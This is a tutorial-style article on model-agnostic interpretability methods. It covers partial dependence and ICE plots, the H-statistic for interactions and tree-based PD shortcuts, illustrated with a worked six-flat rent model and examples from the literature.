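# Partial dependence, ICE and ALE plots and anchor rules: how they explain a model's predictions

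## Models, features and the example used throughout

Partial dependence plots, individual conditional expectation (ICE) plots, accumulated local effects (ALE) plots and anchors are four methods for explaining the predictions of a machine-learning model. In all four, an analyst feeds the model altered inputs and looks for a pattern in its predictions, without examining its internal workings. The three kinds of plot show the pattern as curves, with the value of one input on the horizontal axis and the prediction, or the change in it, on the vertical axis. An anchor is an if-then rule with a short list of conditions under which the model nearly always gives the same answer.

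### Querying a model without looking inside it

A learning algorithm builds a model from training data, a list of past cases that records some measured properties of each case and its outcome. The model is a function, f, that takes the properties of a case, old or new, and returns a prediction. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, writes the relation as f(x) ≈ E[Y | X = x], which means that for a case with properties x, the model approximates the average outcome Y among cases with those properties. For models that choose among categories instead of estimating a quantity, Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, let f be the score of one category. They assume nothing about the structure of f, so it may be a deep neural network, a collection of decision trees or anything else that turns an input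 into a number.

A feature is a property that the model takes as input, such as a person's age or the floor area of a flat. Other authors call it a predictor, covariate or input variable.

People call a model a black box when they cannot tell from its workings why it predicts what it does, even if those workings are not secret. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) explains, among other things, a model of 400 decision trees that predicts whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars a year. Anyone with the model file could print all 400 trees, but nobody could tell from the printout how the predictions depend on marital status. An analyst can easily change the marital status in one person's record, though, then run the model again and compare the two predictions.

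An explanation method is model-agnostic if it needs only the model's outputs on inputs the analyst chooses. *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (2008) points out that computing partial dependence requires only the model's output at various points. Many older methods depend on the internal workings of one kind of model. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) list several in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, including a way to picture the layers of a neural network and the nomogram, a chart that shows how much each variable contributes to a support vector machine (a classifier that separates categories by a boundary with a wide margin).

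The main argument for the model-agnostic approach is its flexibility. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, argue that it leaves developers free to choose whichever model works best and to change the form of the explanation to suit the audience. They concede that in some applications a model simple enough to read is just as accurate, and that people then prefer it for its transparency. *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2021), a survey for practitioners, adds that an analyst can run the same method on two competing models and compare the results. It also notes a drawback: a model-agnostic method relies only on a sample of the model's inputs and outputs, so another sample may yield a somewhat different explanation. Someone must also decide before sampling which altered inputs to test, and much of the disagreement over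 the four tools stems from that decision.

### Explaining one prediction and explaining the whole model

A tenant who wants to know why a model puts her flat's rent at 800 euros needs a local explanation, which concerns a single case. A landlords' association that wants to know how the model treats floor area in general needs a global one. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) makes the same distinction between measures of importance, where a global measure covers the entire range of possible inputs and a local measure covers a single point in it.

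Ribeiro and colleagues justify local explanations in *Anchors* by the complexity of modern models. The whole of f may be too intricate to describe briefly, while its behaviour around one case is often simple enough to state. Such a statement holds only near that case, and a reader may not know how far from the case it applies. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, a survey for engineers, treat local and global explanations as complementary. They recommend global methods for overall trends and for checking that a model respects the physics, and local methods for particular points of interest such as a failure or an optimal design.

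*Annexe 3*, published by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, has a table that labels explanation methods as global or local. It labels partial dependence plots and ALE plots global and ICE plots local. It lists anchors in the same row as LIME, a method that fits a simple model around one prediction, and labels both local. The local label is slightly too simple for ICE plots, because each curve belongs to one case, but analysts usually draw the curves of many cases together, and the full set describes the model as a whole.

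Sarpong and Commey reserve the word attribution for dividing a single prediction into contributions from its features, such as an amount in euros for the area and another for the rooms. Familiar examples are LIME and SHAP, which takes its division rule from game theory. Partial dependence, ICE and ALE curves show how the prediction changes as a feature changes, and an anchor gives conditions that suffice for the prediction, so none of these four tools produces an attribution.

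### Six flats and a rent model

Take a data set of six flats with two features: the floor area, in tens of square metres, and the number of rooms. The model is

f = 10 × area + 5 × area × rooms,

and its output is a monthly rent in tens of euros. The smallest flat, with 10 square metres and one room, gets 10 × 1 + 5 × 1 × 1 = 15, or 150 euros.

| Area (tens of m²) | Rooms | Predicted rent (tens of euros) |
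|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 15 |
| 2 | 1 | 30 |
| 3 | 2 | 60 |
| 4 | 2 | 80 |
| 5 | 3 | 125 |
| 6 | 3 | 150 |

The formula is given here, so a reader can check by hand what a curve or a rule shows about the model. An analyst with a real model has no such formula, or has one far too long to read, and sees only the model's predictions for the inputs she gives it. She could plot the whole function f as a surface if it had only two features, such as area and rooms, but real models can have too many features for that. Friedman (2001), in *Greedy Function Approximation*, fitted a model of income to 13 features from a survey of shopping-mall customers.

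In this model area and rooms interact. *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* defines an interaction between two variables as a case where the change in the prediction from altering one depends on the value of the other. Ten extra square metres add 10 + 5 × rooms to the predicted rent, which makes 150 euros for a one-room flat and 250 euros for a three-room flat. It works the other way round as well: an extra room adds 50 euros at 10 square metres and 300 euros at 60. For numeric features the paper puts the definition as a formula,

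E[(∂²f / ∂area ∂rooms)²] > 0.

The term in round brackets is the rate at which the effect of area changes with the number of rooms. Here it equals 5 everywhere, so the average of its square is 25 and the condition holds. A model without the interaction, such as 10 × area + 5 × rooms, is additive. Each feature's contribution does not depend on the other feature's value, so the term is zero.

The two features are also correlated, meaning that larger flats tend to have more rooms. Their correlation coefficient is about 0.96, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect rising straight line. Correlation is a property of the flats, whereas interaction is a property of f, so either can occur without the other. If the data held one flat for every pairing of the six areas with the three room counts, 18 in all, the correlation would vanish but the interaction would remain, because the formula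 would be the same. With the additive model and the original six flats, there is correlation but no interaction.

However, correlation makes interactions hard to identify from data. Suppose a rival model ignores rooms and looks up the rent by area alone: 15 for an area of 1, 30 for 2, and so on down the table. It contains no interaction, yet it agrees with f exactly on all six flats. The two models differ only on flats that are not in the data. For 10 square metres and three rooms, f returns 250 euros and the rival 150. *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* warns that when features are strongly correlated, even a highly accurate model can contain interactions that are absent from the process it imitates. The tools explain the model, and Friedman allows conclusions about the underlying process only to the extent that the model reflects it at least qualitatively.

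Because of the correlation, it also matters how an analyst fills in the number of rooms when she studies area. The marginal distribution of rooms is their spread over the whole data set, where one, two and three rooms each occur in a third of the flats. The conditional distribution is their spread among flats of a given area. At 10 square metres, one room has probability 1, and at 60 square metres, three rooms have probability 1. Apley writes the marginal distribution of a second feature as p₂(x₂) and its conditional distribution, given the first, as p₂|₁(x₂ | x₁). This example has only one flat at each area, so each conditional distribution is based on a single case. In larger data sets, analysts pool cases with similar values.

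An analyst who draws room counts from the marginal distribution will query the model about a three-room flat of 10 square metres one time in three. The data contain no similar flats, so the model's prediction is an extrapolation. Drawing from the conditional distribution avoids such flats, but then the room count changes whenever the area does. Sarpong and Commey note, for attribution methods, that the marginal and conditional approaches agree only when the features are independent. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* describes high correlation between features as usual in supervised learning and reports that the two approaches then often give drastically different results.

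### Four tools, from 2001 to 2018

Partial dependence plots are the oldest of the four methods. Friedman introduced them in October 2001 in a paper mainly about gradient boosting, which builds a model from many small decision trees. In 2013, Goldstein and colleagues introduced ICE plots, which split Friedman's average curve into one curve per case. Apley proposed ALE plots in December 2016 to address the problems that correlated features cause for partial dependence plots. Later papers such as *Statistical inference using machine learning and classical techniques* (2023) cite the 2020 version by Apley and Jingyu Zhu. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin described a prototype of anchors, called aLIME, in *Nothing Else Matters* (2016) and published the full method in April 2018.

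Friedman designed partial dependence plots mainly for boosted trees but recommended them for any black-box method, including neural networks, support vector machines and nearest neighbours (prediction from the most similar past cases). ICE plots, ALE plots and anchor rules can also be used with any black-box model. *Bridging the Gap Between Machine Learning and Sensitivity Analysis* (2023) groups partial dependence, ICE and ALE as techniques that query the model with different feature values. An anchor search also queries the model, using whole sets of altered inputs.

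All four methods require inputs that a person can name. Tables have these because each column has a heading, but text and images take more work. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a neural network that judged whether film reviews were favourable. The network received each sentence as a string of numbers with no readable meaning, so they described the input by the words present in it and altered sentences by swapping words. An anchor can then be a pair of words. For example, when a sentence contains both "not" and "bad", the network almost always predicts a favourable review. For photographs, they used patches of the picture instead of words.

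Curves suit fewer kinds of data, because they need a feature with a range of values to plot along an axis. Floor area has such a range, but the presence of the word "bad" can only be yes or no. Friedman also covered categorical features, using bars instead of a line, but the method is most informative for measured quantities, and analysts still mostly apply it to tables of them. For example, *BRP-GABLE* (2026), a paper on rule-based prediction, contains ALE curves for the continuous features of a Cox model, a standard statistical model of the time until an event such as death or relapse. It splits each feature's range into 20 intervals, and the vertical axis shows the feature's contribution to the logarithm of the predicted relative risk.

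## Partial dependence: the average prediction as one feature changes

A partial dependence (PD) curve shows what a model would predict on average if every case had the same value of one feature and kept its own values of all the others. Write x for the feature under study and Z for the remaining features. *Greedy Function Approximation* defines the curve as an expectation,

PD(x) = E[f(x, Z)],

where the average runs over the marginal distribution of Z. Nobody knows that distribution exactly, so the analyst estimates it with the N cases at hand:

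PD(x) ≈ (1/N) × Σ f(x, zᵢ),

where zᵢ stands for the other features of case i.

### The procedure on six flats

To draw the curve for floor area, the analyst picks a list of areas, called the grid. She copies the data set, overwrites the area of all six flats with the first value on the grid, runs the model on the six altered flats and averages the predictions. She repeats this for each remaining value and joins the averages with a line. In the table below, each room count stands for two flats, and rents are in tens of euros.

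| Area given to every flat | Flats with 1 room | Flats with 2 rooms | Flats with 3 rooms | Average (PD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 20 |
| 2 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 40 |
| 3 | 45 | 60 | 75 | 60 |
| 4 | 60 | 80 | 100 | 80 |
| 5 | 75 | 100 | 125 | 100 |
| 6 | 90 | 120 | 150 | 120 |

The average prediction rises by 200 euros for every ten square metres, or 20 euros per square metre. The model's formula gives the same result, because the flats have two rooms on average and 10 × area + 5 × area × 2 = 20 × area.

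The PD curve rises by 100, from 20 to 120, while the model's predictions for the real flats rise by 135, from 15 to 150. The largest real flat has two more rooms than the smallest, which also raises its prediction. The PD curve excludes the effect of these extra rooms because the mix of room counts is the same at every point on the grid.

### What the curve recovers exactly

Suppose the model is additive, so that f = g(x) + h(Z) for some functions g and h. Averaging over Z leaves g(x) untouched and turns h(Z) into a constant:

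PD(x) = g(x) + E[h(Z)].

The curve is then g itself, moved up or down. Its shape is exact and its height carries no information about g. If the model is multiplicative, f = g(x) × h(Z), the same step gives

PD(x) = g(x) × E[h(Z)],

which is g stretched or shrunk by a constant factor, provided that the average of h is not zero.

The rent model is multiplicative, because 10 × area + 5 × area × rooms equals area × (10 + 5 × rooms). The bracket averages 20 over the six flats, so the PD curve is 20 × area, a straight line through zero like the factor "area". An interaction therefore does not necessarily distort the shape of the curve, but the slope of 20 is an average over flats with different slopes, such as 15 for one-room flats and 25 for three-room flats.

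Friedman compares partial dependence with a more obvious summary, the average prediction among cases that actually have a given value of x. For the additive model 10 × area + 5 × rooms, the PD curve for area correctly rises by 10 at each step. The predictions for the real flats are 15, 25, 40, 50, 65 and 75, so the steps in the other summary alternate between 10 and 15. The extra 5 appears whenever the next larger flat also has one more room, but a reader would credit it to area. This summary recovers g only if x and Z are independent.

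Most models are neither additive nor multiplicative, but the closer a model is to either form, the better the PD curve describes it. To check how close a model is, Friedman suggests computing the PD function of x and that of all the other features together, then correlating the model's predictions with the sum or the product of the two. On the six flats, the product correlates perfectly with the predictions, and the best weighted sum has a correlation of 0.994. Most analysts would conclude from the second figure that the model is additive, which it is not. The sum fits almost as well as the product because area and rooms move together so closely in these data. Friedman also suggests plotting f against x for a few randomly chosen cases to see how much the curves vary, an idea that ICE plots later extended to every case.

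### Grids, categories and scales

An evenly spaced grid is the simplest, but it works badly for a feature with a long tail. Friedman's paper, for example, analyses 13,317 garnets, which are minerals from the earth's mantle, and many of their chemical concentrations have a few very large values. An even grid over the full range of one of these features would put most of its points where there are hardly any garnets. A quantile grid avoids this because it spaces its points so that the same number of cases lie between neighbouring points.

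Another remedy is to cut off the tails. The PD function in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, does this by default. According to its reference page, *partial_dependence*, the grid has 100 evenly spaced points between the 5th and the 95th percentile of the feature. A feature with fewer than 100 distinct values gets one grid point per distinct value, so the six flats would need only six points. A newer edition of the page also lists a setting for custom grid values. With any grid, it helps to mark where the data lie. Friedman printed a tick under his curves at every tenth percentile, so widely spaced ticks show where a curve rests on few cases.

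For a categorical feature, the grid is the list of categories. If the data recorded each flat's type of heating, the analyst would set the heating to gas for all six flats and average the predictions, do the same for electric heating, and draw a bar for each average. In scikit-learn she has to declare which features are categorical, because by default the function assumes that none are.

When a model chooses between two categories, the vertical axis can show either the probability p or the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which run from minus infinity to plus infinity and are zero at p = 0.5. Suppose a second model estimates the probability that a flat goes to a family, with log-odds equal to 2 × area + rooms − 9.

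| Area given to every flat | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-odds | −5 | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Average probability | 1% | 6% | 30% | 70% | 94% | 99% |

The curve is a straight line on the log-odds scale and S-shaped on the probability scale, and both are correct. An analyst who saw only the S-shape might conclude that area stops mattering above 50 square metres. But the model still adds the same amount to the log-odds at every step, and the curve flattens because the probability is already close to 100 per cent. She also cannot convert one curve into the other afterwards. At the area where the average log-odds is −1, for example, converting that average gives a probability of 27 per cent, but the average probability is 30 per cent.

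The recovery result for additive models also depends on the scale. This model is additive in log-odds but not in probability. Going from 20 to 30 square metres adds 10 percentage points to the predicted probability for a one-room flat and 38 for a three-room flat. Log-odds are therefore better for studying how such a model combines its features, though probabilities are easier to explain to someone who has to act on them.

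### Two features at once, and the H-statistic

The definition also works when x is a pair of features. The analyst sets both to each combination of values in turn, averages over the rest, and plots the result as a surface, a contour map or a heat map. In the flats example, area and rooms are the only features, so there is nothing left to average over and the surface is the model itself. *pdp*, an article on an R package for these plots, gives one to three as the typical number of features, though even three are hard to show on a page.

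A surface for two features can show an interaction that their separate curves hide. In the garnet study, Friedman modelled titanium concentration, and the two most influential inputs were gallium and zirconium. Each had a rising curve. Their joint surface showed that the prediction hardly depends on either one when the other is at its lowest, and that the effect of each grows as the other increases. The scikit-learn user guide's chapter *Partial Dependence and Individual Conditional Expectation plots* has a similar example with a model of bicycle rentals, where the prediction depends on both temperature and humidity below 20 degrees Celsius but mainly on humidity above that.

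With 13 features there are 78 pairs, too many surfaces to inspect by eye. In *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, Friedman and Bogdan Popescu therefore proposed a number for each pair, the H-statistic. If two features do not interact, their joint surface is the sum of their two separate curves, so the statistic measures how far the surface departs from that sum:

H² = Σ [PD(areaᵢ, roomsᵢ) − PD(areaᵢ) − PD(roomsᵢ)]² / Σ PD(areaᵢ, roomsᵢ)².

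Both sums run over the cases in the data, and each PD function is first shifted so its mean over those cases is zero. H² is the share of the surface's variance that the two curves don't explain, and it is zero when there is no interaction. A related statistic tests whether one feature interacts with any other feature, and another tests for interactions among three features that interactions between pairs don't account for.

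H² is about 0.011 for the six flats and 0.034 for the 18 flats that pair every area with every room count, although the model is the same. The interaction matters most for flats that depart from the usual pattern, such as a small flat with many rooms, and the original six include none. A low H² can therefore mean either that the features hardly interact or that the data contain few cases where the interaction would show.

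A pair with almost no effect can also have a very high H², because the denominator contains only the variance of the pair's own surface. Suppose the rent of the 18 flats depends on the distance to the city centre, plus the term 0.1 × (area − 3.5) × (rooms − 2). The separate curves for area and rooms are flat, so the surface is all interaction and H² is 1, yet the term never changes a rent by more than 2.50 euros. Friedman and Popescu point out this weakness and suggest dividing by the variance of the whole model's predictions when only influential interactions are of interest.

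They also warn that H is rarely zero, even if the process behind the data has no interactions, because a model trained on a finite sample will contain some by chance. To estimate how large H gets by chance, they fit an additive model, shuffle its errors among the cases and add them to its predictions. This produces an artificial data set known to contain no interactions. They retrain the full model on this data set, compute H, and repeat the procedure several times. The original H counts as evidence of an interaction only if it is well above these reference values.

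The method worked well in their test on 5,000 artificial cases with 100 features, eight of which affected the outcome. After they subtracted the average of ten reference runs, the statistics identified the one three-way interaction and one two-way interaction they had built in, and showed no interactions for the three influential features whose effects were purely additive. However, they drew the features independently, so the test did not cover the spurious interactions that correlated features can cause. For tree models, they reduce these interactions during training by favouring repeated splits on the same feature within a branch, which makes a correlated feature less likely to be used in that branch too.

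### Cost, and a shortcut for trees

Computing one curve takes one prediction per case at each grid point, so 100 grid points and 10,000 cases require a million predictions. With the same cases, a surface on a 100 by 100 grid requires 100 million. H also takes many predictions, because its formula uses the surface's value at every case, and each of those values is an average over all cases. For one pair of features and 5,000 cases with distinct values, that is 25 million predictions, not counting any reference runs. The usual way to reduce the number is to average over a random subset of the cases, which introduces some sampling error.

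For decision trees, Friedman gave a shortcut that needs only the data the tree already stores. A tree sends each case down a series of splits to a final node, or leaf, which holds a prediction. The shortcut starts at the top with a weight of 1. At a split on the feature under study, it follows the branch that fits the chosen value. At a split on any other feature, it follows both branches and multiplies the weight of each by the fraction of training cases that went that way. The result is the weighted average of the predictions in the leaves it reaches. For a boosted model, the shortcut combines the results of the trees.

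scikit-learn calls this method "recursion" and the plain average over cases "brute". The guide says that the two should usually be close, but will probably disagree when features are correlated. The brute method then averages over artificial cases that are very improbable, and the shortcut treats those cases differently.

A small tree trained on the six rents shows how. It splits first on area at 3.5. It then splits the three smaller flats into those with one room (prediction 22.5) and the one with two rooms (60), and the three larger flats into the one with two rooms (80) and those with three (137.5). To find the PD value for a small area, the brute method sends all six flats down the small-area branch. The two with one room get 22.5 and the other four get 60, so the average is 47.5. The shortcut weights the same two leaves by their shares of the three training flats that reached that branch,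 two thirds and one third, which gives 35. For a large area, the brute method gives 99.2 and the shortcut 118.3.

The step from small to large is 52 by one method and 83 by the other. The shortcut's values are exactly the average predictions among the real small and large flats. Friedman had argued against that summary because it mixes the effect of rooms into the effect of area. The values match these averages because the tree splits on area first, so the fractions further down come only from flats of similar area. If the tree had split on rooms first, the fractions at that split would have come from all the flats.

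The answer therefore depends on how the tree is arranged, not only on what it predicts. In *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees*, Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2024) prove this with two trees that make identical predictions for every input but test their two features in opposite order. At the same value of the same feature, the shortcut returns 5 for one tree and −0.5 for the other. The true average is −0.5, and more data would not bring the 5 any closer to it.

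Liu and colleagues also measured how much this matters in practice. They trained boosted trees on 96 public data sets, split each model into the separate effects of its features and their interactions, and ranked those effects by size. In 33 data sets, the shortcut's estimate of the size of at least one leading effect was off by more than 30 per cent. Averaging properly over a random sample of only 100 cases led to errors that large in 9 data sets. A small random sample therefore seems a safer way to reduce computation than the shortcut.

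Their own algorithm, FastPD, keeps most of the speed and computes the brute average exactly. For each leaf, it records which cases would reach it if the tree had no splits on the feature under study. In the tree of flats, two of the six would reach the one-room leaf and four the leaf beside it, which gives the correct 47.5. In a test with seven features, Liu and colleagues computed the PD functions of all combinations of features. With 1,000 cases, the brute method took 217 seconds and FastPD less than 0.2. With 8,000 cases, the brute method took almost four hours and FastPD 1.3 seconds. The brute version was a simple Python script, which explains some of the gap but not why it took 63 times as long on eight times the data.

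In scikit-learn the shortcut is the default for the boosted trees, single regression trees and random-forest regressors that support it, so an analyst may use it without choosing it. The scikit-learn documentation gives further reasons why the shortcut's results can differ from the brute average. For a classifier, the shortcut always uses the model's raw score, usually the log-odds, whereas the brute method uses probabilities when they are available. For two of the boosting models, the shortcut ignores the starting prediction to which the trees add their corrections. By default this shifts the whole curve by a constant, but if the starting prediction varies from case to case, the curve is wrong. ICE curves require the brute method, so adding them to a plot can change the average curve.

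Even an exact average can stay constant when the feature affects every prediction, because curves that rise for some cases can cancel out curves that fall for others. The average can also include predictions for inputs that do not occur in reality, such as the three-room flat of 10 square metres used for two of the six predictions in the first row of the rent table.

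## ICE plots: one curve for each case

An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve shows how the prediction for one case changes as one feature varies and the case keeps its own values of all the others. For case i,

ICEᵢ(x) = f(x, zᵢ),

where zᵢ again stands for the case's other features. An ICE plot puts the curves of many cases on the same axes. *midr* (2025), a paper on an R package for interpreting models, uses the name ceteris paribus curve for a single one of them, from the Latin for "other things being equal".

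The PD curve is the average of the ICE curves, because its formula sums f(x, zᵢ) over the N cases and divides by N. Computing a PD curve by the brute method therefore produces every prediction needed for the ICE plot. In the table of altered rents for the six flats, the column for each room count is an ICE curve, and the last column is their average. Only three lines are visible, with slopes of 15, 20 and 25, because flats with the same number of rooms have the same curve. The PD curve's slope of 20 matches only the two-room flats, so it is wrong for the other four.

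"Conditional" in the name means that the other features stay fixed at zᵢ. It does not refer to the conditional distribution, since a three-room flat keeps its three rooms even when the analyst sets its area to 10 square metres.

### A flat average made of steep curves

Goldstein and colleagues demonstrated the need for individual curves with a simulation in which the average hides a strong effect completely. They generated 1,000 cases from the formula

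Y = 0.2 X₁ − 5 X₂ + 10 X₂ × 1(X₃ ≥ 0) + noise,

where 1(X₃ ≥ 0) equals 1 if X₃ is at least zero and 0 otherwise. The three features are independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 1. They then trained a boosted-tree model on these cases, with trees deep enough to capture interactions among three features.

The model's PD curve for X₂ is almost flat, which suggests that X₂ hardly matters. The ICE plot has two groups of curves, one rising and one falling, both roughly straight. The formula explains why. When X₃ is negative, the last term disappears and the slope in X₂ is −5. Otherwise the slope is −5 + 10 = 5. Half the cases fall on each side of zero, and X₁ averages zero, so

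PD(x₂) = 0.2 × 0 − 5x₂ + 10x₂ × ½ = 0.

Moving X₂ from −1 to 1 changes the expected outcome of every case by 10, upwards for half of them and downwards for the rest. These changes cancel exactly in the PD curve only because the split is even. If a share p of the cases had X₃ ≥ 0, the PD slope would be 10p − 5. With p = 0.7, the PD curve would have a slope of 2 and look like an ordinary, modest effect, although no case in the data has a slope near 2.

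Goldstein and colleagues found similar cancellation in data from a clinical trial in which 156 patients with depression received either cognitive therapy or the antidepressant paroxetine. Their model, a sum of many small trees, used the treatment and 37 other features to predict each patient's score on the Hamilton depression scale after 15 weeks. The average predicted score was the same for both treatments, but switching an individual patient from therapy to paroxetine changed the prediction by between −3 and +3 points. That range is almost 20 per cent of the spread in observed scores.

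### Why parallel curves mean no interaction

If the feature under study does not interact with any other, the model has the form f = g(x) + h(z). The gap between the curves of two cases i and j is then

ICEᵢ(x) − ICEⱼ(x) = h(zᵢ) − h(zⱼ).

This gap does not depend on x, so the curves are parallel. Conversely, if the curves are parallel for every possible z, then for any reference value x*, the difference f(x, z) − f(x*, z) is the same function of x for all cases. Calling this function g(x) gives f(x, z) = g(x) + f(x*, z), which is additive. A real plot contains curves only for the observed cases, so parallel curves rule out an interaction only for those cases and over the range of the grid. In the flats example the curves are not parallel, since the gap between one-room and three-room flats grows from 100 euros at 10 square metres to 600 at 60.

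Goldstein and colleagues checked for parallel ICE curves in a model that could include an interaction absent from the data. They generated 1,000 cases from Y = X₁² + X₂ + noise and fitted a sum of smooth curves with an unnecessary term in the product X₁X₂. The ICE curves for X₁ were parabolas of nearly the same shape at different heights, which showed that the extra term had little effect on the model's predictions. The PD curve alone could not have shown this, because it is a single curve whether or not the ICE curves are parallel.

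Whether curves are parallel also depends on the scale. For example, the model that estimates whether a flat goes to a family has parallel ICE curves in log-odds but not in probabilities. An analyst who sees diverging probability curves should therefore check the log-odds before she concludes that features interact. Sometimes the probability curves are enough to rule out the scale as the cause. The textbook chapter *Individual Conditional Expectation (ICE)* plots predicted cervical cancer risk by age, using a random forest (an average of many trees trained on random samples of the data). For most women the predicted probability rises at around age 50, but for the few who start above 0.4 it hardly changes. The same addition to the log-odds moves a probability of 0.4 further than a probability near zero, so the scale cannot explain these flat curves.

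### Centring the curves and plotting their slopes

ICE curves often start at very different heights, and differences in shape are then hard to see. A centred ICE plot removes the differences in height by subtracting each curve's value at a reference point x*:

centred ICEᵢ(x) = f(x, zᵢ) − f(x*, zᵢ).

All curves are now zero at x*, and the height elsewhere is the total change in the prediction since that point. If the model is additive in the feature, the curves collapse into one. With a reference area of 10 square metres, the flats' curves reach these heights at 60 square metres, in tens of euros:

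| | 1 room | 2 rooms | 3 rooms | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICE curve at area 1 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 20 |
| ICE curve at area 6 | 90 | 120 | 150 | 120 |
| Centred curve at area 6 | 75 | 100 | 125 | 100 |

Goldstein and colleagues found plots easiest to read when the reference point x* is the lowest or highest observed value, and scikit-learn uses the first value on the horizontal axis. However, an extreme reference point can be unrealistic for some cases. The three-room curve in the table starts from the predicted rent of a three-room flat of 10 square metres, and the data contain no such flat. If the model's prediction for that flat is wrong, the error shifts the entire centred curve.

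Their main example is a random forest that predicts the median home price of census tracts around Boston. The PD curve for the age of a tract's homes is nearly flat, with perhaps a slight fall. When the ICE curves are centred at the lowest age, some clearly rise and others fall, and the differences between them reach about 14 per cent of the range of observed prices. Goldstein and colleagues add a second vertical axis showing percentages of this range, to help readers judge whether a visible spread is large enough to matter.

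Another option is to subtract each curve's own average. Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023) prove in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* that this removes everything that does not involve the feature under study, so any remaining spread between the curves comes from interactions. For example, if f = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂ and each feature averages zero, the centred curve for x₁ is x₁ + x₁x₂. The separate terms x₂ and x₃ disappear, so the curves differ only because of the interaction x₁x₂.

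With either method, the spread of the curves at a given value depends partly on the centring. If the reference point is 10 square metres, the flats' curves fan out from there. If the analyst subtracts each curve's average instead, the curves cross at 35 square metres and are furthest apart at both ends. But the interaction in this model is equally strong at every area. Comparing the curves' slopes is a better way to see where along the range a feature interacts.

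The derivative ICE plot does this by drawing the slope of each curve, ∂f/∂x, at every value of x. For an additive model, all the slopes equal g′(x), so the plot is a single line. The flats give three horizontal lines at 15, 20 and 25. Below the main plot, Goldstein and colleagues add a strip showing the standard deviation of the slopes at each value of x, which for the flats is about 4.1 everywhere. In the Boston model, the slopes stay close to zero until the age feature reaches about 60. After that, some are positive and some negative, so the interaction is confined to tracts with older homes.

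The strip is most useful when an interaction is concentrated in a narrow range. In the simulated data with the cancelling slopes, raising X₃ has no effect until it crosses zero, where the expected outcome changes by 10X₂. It rises by 8 for a case with X₂ = 0.8 and falls by 8 for a case with X₂ = −0.8. These changes cancel on average, so the PD curve for X₃ is also flat, but the strip has a sharp peak between about −0.025 and 0.025.

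However, a peak may come from the fitted model rather than the process that generated the data. In *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) fitted a random forest to data from a near-copy of the simulation, in which the slope in X₂ is either −6 or 6. They concluded from the derivative plot that the predictions depend most on other features when X₂ is close to zero. But in the formula, the slopes differ by the same amount at every value of X₂, so the peak must come from the forest or from the way the slopes were estimated.

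Estimating slopes is particularly awkward for trees. Their predictions change in steps, so the exact slope is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps. Goldstein and colleagues smooth each curve before computing its slope, so the result also depends on the smoother. The textbook chapter calls derivative plots slow to compute and rather impractical. Centred curves are probably the better default, with slopes reserved for questions about where an interaction occurs.

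### Colouring the curves by a second feature

Diverging curves show that a feature interacts with another, but not which one. To find it, Goldstein and colleagues colour each curve by a second feature, using separate colours for categories or a light-to-dark gradient for numbers. In the Boston plot, they colour each tract's curve by whether its homes have more rooms than the median tract. The predicted price mostly rises with age in tracts with larger homes and falls in the others. In the depression trial, colouring by marital status suggested that the model generally predicts better results from cognitive therapy for married patients and from paroxetine for unmarried ones.

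A clear colour pattern can appear even if the model doesn't use the second feature, because that feature may be correlated with one the model does use. If the model's interaction is between age and income, and larger homes are mostly in richer districts, colouring the curves by rooms would look much the same as colouring them by income. The analyst can check the pair with a two-feature PD surface or the H-statistic, though both are less reliable when features are correlated.

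### A visual test for additivity

Everything so far concerns the model. Goldstein and colleagues also asked whether an interaction in an ICE plot exists in the process that produced the data. It may not, since *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a guide for clinical researchers, lists noise, overfitting and limited data as other sources of diverging curves. Their test hides the real plot among plots from artificial data that contain no interaction with the feature under study, and asks a viewer to find it. It works as follows:

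1. Fit an additive model, g(x) + h(z), to the data, by adjusting g and h in turn until they stop changing. Keep its predictions and its errors.
2. Shuffle the errors among the cases, or flip their signs at random if their size varies from case to case, and add them to the predictions. This gives artificial outcomes from a process known to be additive.
3. Train the original type of model on the artificial outcomes and draw its ICE plot. Any diverging curves in it are due to chance or to the learning algorithm.
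4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 19 such plots, and place the real one among them at random.

If the process is truly additive, the real plot is one of 20 similar plots, and a viewer has a 1 in 20 chance of picking it. A correct choice is therefore significant at the 5 per cent level. Friedman and Popescu's reference runs for the H-statistic use the same idea but compare numbers instead of plots. The advantage of using a viewer is that they don't need to know in advance what form an interaction might take.

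Goldstein and colleagues report that the real plot stands out clearly for treatment in the depression trial. The evidence was weaker when they applied the test to pH in a neural network that predicts white wine quality. Two of the 20 plots looked more extreme than the rest, and only one of them was real. A viewer who picked the real one would have a valid result at the 5 per cent level, but could easily have picked the other.

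The depression result should be treated with some caution because the test is only valid if the viewer has not seen the real plot before, and readers of the paper see it several pages earlier. The significance level also depends on the additive model in step 1 fitting well. If it fits badly, the artificial data differ from the real data in ways unrelated to interactions, and a viewer may recognise the real plot by those differences.

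### Marking the real cases to expose extrapolation

One point on each ICE curve is the prediction for a real case, at that case's own value of x. The other points are predictions for altered inputs. Goldstein and colleagues mark the real point with a dot, so long stretches without dots show where the model may be extrapolating.

They tested this with the formula Y = 10X₁² + 1(X₂ ≥ 0) + noise and data in which X₁ and X₂ are never both positive. On the curves of cases with positive X₂, the dots for X₁ all lie to the left of zero. The random forest's predictions still rise roughly in line with X₁² to the right of zero. This matches the formula, but the data contain no cases there, and another learning algorithm would probably extrapolate differently.

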